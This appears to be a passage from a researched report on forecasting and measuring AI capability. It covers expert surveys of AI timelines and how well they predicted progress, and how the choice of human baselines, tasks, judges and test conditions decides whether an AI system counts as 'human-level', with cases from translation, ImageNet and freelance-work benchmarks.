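Panels of experts normally assign readiness levels, but this is slow and the experts don't always agree. Vasquez and colleagues tried to automate the work with RAIL, a system of language models. One agent reads a project description and decides which readiness level the evidence supports. Six others each look for a deficiency in one dimension and must quote the passage that shows it. An ordinary program takes the minimum, and a "chief" agent may then lower the result but not raise it.

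In August 2026, they tried the system on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institute. The paper compares automatic methods with one another and gives no accuracy figure, because no expert had assigned levels to the theses. A single model using the original NASA scale gave an average level of 4.7. Using Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' version of the scale, the same model gave an average of 6.2 and put six of the ten theses at level 7. RAIL's average was 4.5.

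Vasquez and colleagues think 6.2 is too high, because student theses are rarely one step from deployment. The single model gave a level of 7 to a thesis that had reconstructed the shape of one object with a real camera, even though its output included the caveat that one object was weak evidence of generality. RAIL gave this thesis a 5. In another case, RAIL found a statement that the test data were unbalanced, which the single model had missed, and lowered the level from 5 to 4.

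These examples are fairly convincing evidence that 6.2 is too high, but they don't show that 4.5 is right. RAIL can only lower levels, so we would expect it to produce low results whether or not they are accurate. The panel of agents also made little difference. A single model using Vasquez and colleagues' own scale already averaged 4.7, so nearly all of the drop from 6.2 came from the wording of the scale.

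They cite only one comparison between a language model and experts, which tested an earlier assistant by Betancourt and colleagues. The assistant's level matched the experts' exactly for four of eight prototypes, was within one level for three more and was further off for the last. Eight prototypes are too few to establish how reliable the assistant is.

### Asking the people who build AI

A readiness level records what people have already done, but forecasters can also use surveys to ask what people could do next. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. That October, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered each person $50, and 2,778 replied, or 15%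 of those with working addresses.

The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Each respondent received four of them, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Respondents were to count a task as "feasible" if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to.

This is a claim about engineering readiness, but it doesn't correspond to any one level on the scale. A task nobody has attempted may be at level 1 and still be feasible if a rich laboratory could finish it within a year. The word "implement" also doesn't specify how finished the result must be. If one respondent pictures a laboratory demonstration at level 4 and another pictures a dependable product at level 8, they could give very different dates even though they agree about the state of the technology.

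In the combined forecast, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house and writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference.

The respondents were experts on AI, but few were practised forecasters. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when machines would surpass people at everything. People who feel strongly about AI might also have been more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. People with first degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates.

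### Every task or every job

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to consider feasibility, ignore adoption, and leave out jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself. Neither repeated the condition about one laboratory and one year.

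In every survey, the forecast date for machines doing all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, since machines that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
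| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, so the 69-year gap doesn't require any individual to have contradicted themselves. But participants were assigned at random and the groups were large (1,714 and 774 usable answers), so a chance difference between the groups can't account for the gap.

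The statistical method doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations either. Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw answers and still found a gap. Among respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations.

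Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Perhaps those who answered about occupations were allowing for wars and other disasters. The forecast chance of machines doing every task by 2047, if nothing disrupts science, was 50%, while the chance of machines doing every occupation didn't reach 20% until 2051. For disruption alone to lower the 2047 chance from 50% to below 20%, respondents would have to think it more than 60% likely within 24 years. Some may have been that pessimistic, but the average AI researcher probably wasn't.

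The two questions also differed in what people were asked beforehand. Before the question about all occupations, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest cases, whereas people who were asked about "every task" could answer without picturing any particular task.

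This explanation is more plausible, and the answers about single jobs support part of it. On average, respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to become replaceable only after 2047, the year by which other respondents gave machines an even chance of doing everything better. They gave those late dates before being asked to name a last job, so that request can't be the whole cause. Thinking about a real occupation seems to be enough to produce later dates. People may associate a job with months of connected work and responsibility for the result, and a "task" with something short and self-contained, like a benchmark question. If so, the 2047 forecast is about something easier than its definition describes. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents the occupation question without the preliminary ones.

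### A given year or a given probability

The survey also varied how people expressed their forecasts. With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. With the fixed-years wording, they gave the chance that it would happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers either way, so a person who says the chance reaches 50% in 20 years should also put the chance within 20 years at 50%.

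The fixed-years wording consistently produced later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities wording. For machines better than humans at every task, the combined answers reached a 50% probability after 34 years with fixed years and after 17 years with fixed probabilities. Adamczewski's raw medians show both this effect and the effect of asking about tasks rather than occupations.

| Question | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
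|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

The published dates combine answers to both wordings, which is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has shown that the correct dates lie in between. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if unimportant changes in a question shift the answers this much, even the average of thousands of answers may be a poor guide.

Experts also disagree more than a single date such as 2116 suggests. Adamczewski found that for the years 2080 and 2100, answers about all occupations fell into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so the average matches hardly anyone's view. Adamczewski recommends merging the questions about tasks and occupations, using the median person instead of the average, and reporting a range. This method gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048,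 the middle half of experts gave answers ranging from 1% to 60%.

Merging the questions prevents readers from picking the date they like, and Adamczewski found that the media and others had reported the earlier date far more often. But merging doesn't resolve the contradiction. If the two forecasts are about the same event, at least one must be badly wrong, and if they are about different events, the merged date isn't a forecast of either.

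### How the forecasts have turned out

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the first survey's forecasts for individual tasks after about six and a half years. The experts had in effect expected nine milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and the experts did slightly better than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. Stretching all their forecast timelines by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so the forecasts weren't heavily biased towards early or late dates.

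The 2023 forecasts have proved less accurate, at least for software and mathematics. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment-processing website from a specification, or fine-tune an open language model to improve its score on a chosen benchmark. By late 2026, AI agents were well able to do both tasks, and often completed software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

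The largest miss was in mathematics. One milestone was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents expected this about 20 years after AI would write a bestselling novel, and even later than machines that do every task better than people. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. How much human input this proof had is still open to argument, but even if that changed the milestone's date by a few years, the difference would be small compared with the decades in the forecast.

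AI systems have progressed more slowly at machine learning research. One milestone requires a system to take a one-sentence research question, conduct a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that this milestone was harder to reach than producing a proof that a computer can check.

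Other milestones are difficult to score at all. One is to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than such a player has played. The survey estimates that the champion Lee Sedol has played about 50,000 games, while the program AlphaGo trained on perhaps a hundred million. A milestone can count as "feasible" even if no laboratory would choose to attempt it. If none does, nobody learns whether one could have succeeded within a year, and the forecast can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Another milestone is to write a novel "good enough" for the New York Times bestseller list. Sales don't reliably show whether a novel meets that standard, because they also depend on how famous the author is.

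Shifts between surveys are also easy to misread. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in 2016 had moved later by 2023, but some of that shift comes from the survey's design rather than growing pessimism. AI Impacts kept every task on the list, even if its own researchers thought AI could already do it, and respondents in 2023 couldn't name a year before 2023. If an earlier respondent expected AI to do a task by 2020, and a later one thinks it can't quite do it yet, the forecast has to move later.

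### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. The results were still "coming soon" when it published its FAQ at the end of October 2025.

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which every month questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records). Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it did.

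The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher price, which should make it easier to meet than the AI Impacts survey's. But it also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. Release and agreement could come years after engineers know how to build the system, so this forecast is not a step back from the survey's 2047.

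The panel's near-term forecasts have been too cautious. At the start of the survey, the best model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after that survey closed. The problems change, so later scores could be lower.

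Not every group has been too cautious. In an open exercise on AI progress in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Half of those forecasters expected machines better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had done about as well as participants who expected such machines later. A good record on benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose date is right, since people who agree on next year's scores can still disagree by decades about human-level AI.

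## What does it take to show that an AI system performs at a human level?

Forecasts of "human-level" AI differ by decades partly because the phrase has no fixed meaning. The AI Impacts survey asked about machines that do every task better than people, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system that outperforms 90% of professionals. To tell whether a system meets either definition, someone has to measure what people can do.

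Researchers comparing an AI system with humans must decide which people to test, which tasks to set, how much time and pay to give participants, and which tools to allow. They must also decide who judges the work and whether the average or the worst result counts. Changing any of these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether the same system performs at a human level.

### Which people and which tasks?

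GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, found that people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question. The best system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 got 39%. Whether that counts as human-level performance depends on whether the system is compared with specialists or with skilled people from other fields.

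The choice of human comparison group no longer matters on this test. Leading models score 85–88% on its best-known subset, against about 70% for specialists, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. In autumn 2025, OpenAI researchers found that models came close to matching professionals on tasks such as writing, web search and administrative work. Around the same time, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents whole freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), such as designing a product or animating an advertisement. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of them. Both studies tested paid computer work, but the freelance projects required many steps to go right and included work with sound, video and 3D models.

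### Time, tools and pay

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much viewing conditions affect people's scores on questions about images. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

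| Time with the image | When people first saw the question | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse and weren't told the question in advance, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. Whether the other seven of those 13 did better than people depended on how the people were tested, which benchmark reports rarely mention.

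More time can also favour people on long tasks. On a set of machine-learning research problems that METR published in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

Tools raise a similar problem. A system with a calculator will beat people at long division unless they have one too. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, therefore recommend giving people whatever tools the AI system has. They add that some tools change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet for the answers.

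People may also use tools that the researchers didn't intend them to use. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of online workers doing a paid summarising task had used a language model, so a baseline from such workers would partly measure the performance of AI.

Pay affects how hard people try. Someone who gets a flat fee per question earns most by answering quickly, which is why GPQA paid bonuses for correct answers. If people would score 85% on a test when careful and 75% when hurrying, a system that scores 80% would be below human level if the people were paid bonuses for correct answers, and above it if they were paid a flat fee.

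### Who judges, and what counts as success?

Many benchmarks score people and models by whether they agree with an official answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The official label for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that scored 60% on this test would beat people only by agreeing more often with whoever wrote the answers.

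A model can also score well on average without meeting the standard for a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff tested models on the organisation's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards they expect of people. The two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. An employer can't use a report that is only two-thirds finished, so the average score is weak evidence of whether the models could do the job.

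Other tests count the worst of several attempts. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for businesses, for example to check invoices or rebook flights. Each model built every agent three times, and the main score used the lowest result on each test case. If any of the three builds didn't work at all, the model scored zero for that task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.1%.

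Counting a case as a success only if every attempt succeeds can reverse a comparison between an AI system and a person. Suppose the system succeeds on 90% of attempts at every case, failing at random, while the person always succeeds on 80% of the cases and always fails on the rest. The system averages 90% and the person 80%. If all three attempts at a case must succeed, the system's score falls to 0.9³, or about 73%, while the person's stays at 80%. Someone who can check the results and try again would prefer the system, but someone for whom one failure is a disaster might prefer the person, whose failures are predictable.

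All these comparisons are between an AI system working alone and a person working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that how well people and AI work together is a separate question. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a model more accurate on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found the model's mistakes harder to predict. A system below human level may therefore be more useful to a team than one above it, and a forecast about AI working alone doesn't carry over to AI working with people, or vice versa.

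### Common faults in human baselines

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues turned advice from measurement theory into a checklist and applied it to 115 published human baselines. Common faults included small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and results reported without a margin of error.

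Kang and colleagues counted the gaps in 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images:

- 52 gave no human baseline.
- 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it.
- One stated a time limit for the people tested, and one stated the resolution of their screens.

Some of the researchers may have tested people carefully and left out the details, so these counts don't show that they tested people badly. But readers can't tell whether the testing was careful, and in Kang and colleagues' own experiment such details changed human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on a single benchmark.

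The reporting is also poor when people act as judges. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, and finds that many left out basic facts needed to repeat the study. The review counted a fact as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, however vaguely, so the real gaps are probably wider.

AI companies' own reports have similar faults. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that such reports may place a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. They propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. A developer would have to describe the human participants, how it recruited them, how their test differed from the model's and what it did to get their best performance. If it tested no people, it would have to explain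 why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only what a report discloses, so a developer could meet it in full with a weak baseline, such as one with too few people to support the conclusion.

### Performance and competence

Even a well-documented test shows only what people and machines did under its conditions. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrowed the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Likewise, a difference between human and machine scores may come from the test rather than from their abilities.

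In one of Firestone's examples, much of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the instructions given to people. An image classifier confidently labeled abstract patterns as everyday objects, while people saw only patterns, and many researchers took this as proof that machine vision is quite different from ours. However, the classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say whatever they liked. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer, they picked it far more often than chance.

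Firestone proposes putting people and machines under the same limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. *HumanVQA* shows why this matters. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images, its makers reported human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6%, even with the question in advance and unlimited time. The images appeared at a fixed size, so the details may have been too small to see. Several models outperformed people under these conditions because they received the image in a form that kept more of the detail. This doesn't show that people are bad at finding small objects, since they would zoom in if they could.

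Test results can also understate what an AI system can do. In *AppSci-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' own harness and 33.3% in Codex, the harness OpenAI makes for its models. The comparison isn't exact because Codex didn't run under the same budget, but anyone who tried only the first harness would have badly underestimated the model.

Forecasters usually want to know about competence, since developers can often improve an unsuitable harness within months. A customer deciding whether to buy a system today should care more about its performance under the conditions of use. A system can do well on either measure without working as a person does. Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it is as accurate as people, and "human-like" if it also makes similar mistakes and is unsure about similar things. For example, a pocket calculator is well above human level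 at arithmetic but is not human-like.

### Chinese–English translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They had defined parity in advance as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the system's translations and for human ones. The test used about 2,000 sentences from a public competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated each translation from 0 to 100. The system's scores were indistinguishable from those of professional translations Microsoft had commissioned.

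Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Showing that takes a different statistical test. But the claim weakened mainly because two other groups tested it with different judges and texts.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and a human translation of the same text, without knowing which was which. Some translators compared single sentences and others compared whole articles.

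| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they slightly preferred the machine translation, though the difference could have been due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. The system translated each sentence separately, so it might give the same company different names in successive sentences, a mistake that only a reader of the whole article would notice. Professionals preferred the human version for fluency even in single sentences, so the change of judges mattered as well as the change from sentences to articles.

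Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the "Chinese" source sentences came from English articles translated into Chinese for the competition. This was a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and is easier to translate back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. They also found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did.

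Microsoft's result was sound as a claim about how crowd workers rated isolated news sentences, half of them translated from English. It didn't support the broader claim that most readers would take from the word "parity".

The field's main annual competition has since switched to professional annotators for its human evaluation, and they increasingly judge whole documents. In 2025 its organisers also chose deliberately difficult texts and subtitled their findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. General-purpose language models have overtaken specialised systems like Microsoft's and can work on a whole document at once, which removes the main cause of the inconsistencies that Läubli and colleagues described. The old evidence against parity therefore has little bearing on current systems. A new claim of parity would still have to specify the languages, the kind of text and the judges,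 because a model may match professionals on German news but not on Icelandic novels.

### Labelling photographs

ImageNet's yearly competition required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each picture and counted as right if one of them matched the official label. To find out how well people do, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The best program of 2014, Google's GoogLeNet, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second person, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12% of a smaller set wrong.

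In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper subtitled *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*. "Human level" meant Karpathy's error rate of 5.1%. If the baseline had been the second person's error rate, GoogLeNet would already have been far above human level a year earlier.

Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). The official labels allow only one answer per picture, even when it shows several things, such as a desk with a computer and a lamp, so the group spent much of a year recording every correct label for 40,000 images. Five people who had trained on the categories then labelled images from the original ImageNet and from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that four of the researchers had built by following the original method.

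Only the newest models, from 2020, were as accurate as the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the people still beat the best model by 4 percentage points on ImageNet and 10 on ImageNetV2. The models' strength was telling apart animals that most people never learn to distinguish. People did about equally well on both collections, but every model did worse on ImageNetV2, so the models' headline scores had overstated how well they would do on new photographs.

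The 2015 claim was therefore about five years early by this stricter standard. By 2022 the best models had passed 97% accuracy when any correct label counted. Vasudevan and colleagues examined each remaining mistake in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* and found that nearly half weren't mistakes, though about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. ImageNet scores now barely distinguish the best models, and researchers test models with harder questions about pictures. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues showed that some models beat people on such questions too, at least when people can't enlarge the image.

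### Scales based on human populations

Each of these cases used its own group of people, so nobody can put the results on one scale. Several groups have proposed common scales.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs (depth) from how many kinds of task it can do (breadth). Depth depends on the share of skilled adults that the system matches or beats. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with people who know both languages.

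| Level | Performance | Narrow systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least half of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| Virtuoso | At least 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | All people | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

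Under the scheme Morris and colleagues used in 2023, a general system reaches a given level only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They placed ChatGPT at "emerging" among general systems, although it was already "competent" at some tasks, such as writing short essays. The scheme makes it easy to see that Deep Blue's ability was deep but not broad. However, it includes no list of tasks and no threshold for "most", so people who accept it can still disagree about a particular system's level.

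Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to fill that gap in March 2026. They divide human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

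Testers would give the AI system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system beats.

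Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. This understates how unusual such a profile would be. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are related, so the share is higher, but still well below half. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means scoring below the median, most people wouldn't meet that standard either.

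This is still a plan, and the published profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. No one has yet shown how much a weakness in one faculty affects practical work.

Limiting the sample to people who finished secondary school leaves out a large share of the world's adults. Romero and colleagues want to use everyone. They start from an existing system called ADeLe, which rates test questions from 0 to 5 on 18 dimensions, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Their idea is that a level should correspond to the share of the world's population that would succeed. If p is that share and L is the level, then

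L = −log_B(p), or equivalently p = B^(−L).

With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. An AI system that succeeds at level 3 in both reasoning and attention would be equally exceptional in both. This comparison is valid only if B is the same for every dimension, so Romero and colleagues set out to measure B.

Romero and colleagues collected questions from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study, along with the share of test-takers who had answered each one correctly. No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do, given the question, the test-takers' result and a description of the test-takers. The models had to allow for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

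The researchers then compared these estimates with the levels and found that B varies widely across dimensions. Going up one level makes success about 32 times rarer for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 17 times rarer for attention and 5 times rarer for knowledge, but makes almost no difference for comprehension. Going up two levels cuts the share of people who succeed about a thousandfold for volume but only 26-fold for knowledge. Comparing an AI system's raw levels across dimensions would therefore be badly misleading. After the correction, current models look stronger relative to people in knowledge than in other dimensions.

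The reliability of these numbers depends on the accuracy of the language models' estimates. To check it, Romero and colleagues gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. The estimates were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on an international school test. On the school test, the estimates' correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83. The models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the results less accurate on that test.

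Estimating for the whole world is also harder than this check, because the world population includes many people unlike anyone who took the tests. The finding that the levels aren't comparable is probably right, since the differences are so large. The exact values of B are much less certain, and for social cognition the method even implied that harder questions are easier.

### Paid freelance work

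Burnell and colleagues do not think tests of mental faculties can replace tests of real work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 real projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours.

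An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human judges independently compare the result with the professional's work, and the majority decides whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

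In the first round the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time. The figure therefore shows little about how reliably judges handle close cases, which become more common as AI improves. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

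People are still needed as judges. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the center's researchers adjusted until it gave earlier models the same overall score as people did. It then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge that can't operate the design software won't notice. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare models, but it can't show how close they are to a professional.

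The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives rates of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the increase up to mid-2026. By then the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, both less than the median professional's price. These changes make the index a better measure of what the models can do, but a 2025 model with the same help would presumably have scored more than 2.5%.

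An automation rate of 41.3% may be fairly close to human level on this index, because human level is itself well below 100%. A second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't match the original work every time. If the two freelancers were equally good, and ties counted as successes, the second would succeed at least half the time. A typical freelancer's rate could be lower than that, because the professionals chose which past work to offer and the researchers removed unsuitable projects. Researchers could measure the human rate by giving some of the projects to other freelancers and having the same judges mark their work.

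The index still covers only part of remote work, with projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, as well as some that the judging software couldn't display. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Two systems with the same automation rate might therefore be able to replace different kinds of freelancers.

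## How many trials does such a claim need?

Microsoft's researchers claimed parity in translation because they found no significant difference between the machine's scores and people's. Any small enough test will give that result, so researchers could get it by stopping early. Suppose a person completes 18 of 20 tasks and an AI system completes 14. The difference isn't statistically significant, because two equally good workers would differ by at least this much about one time in four. But the true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 percentage points in the AI system's favour to 44 in the person's.

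### Setting a margin

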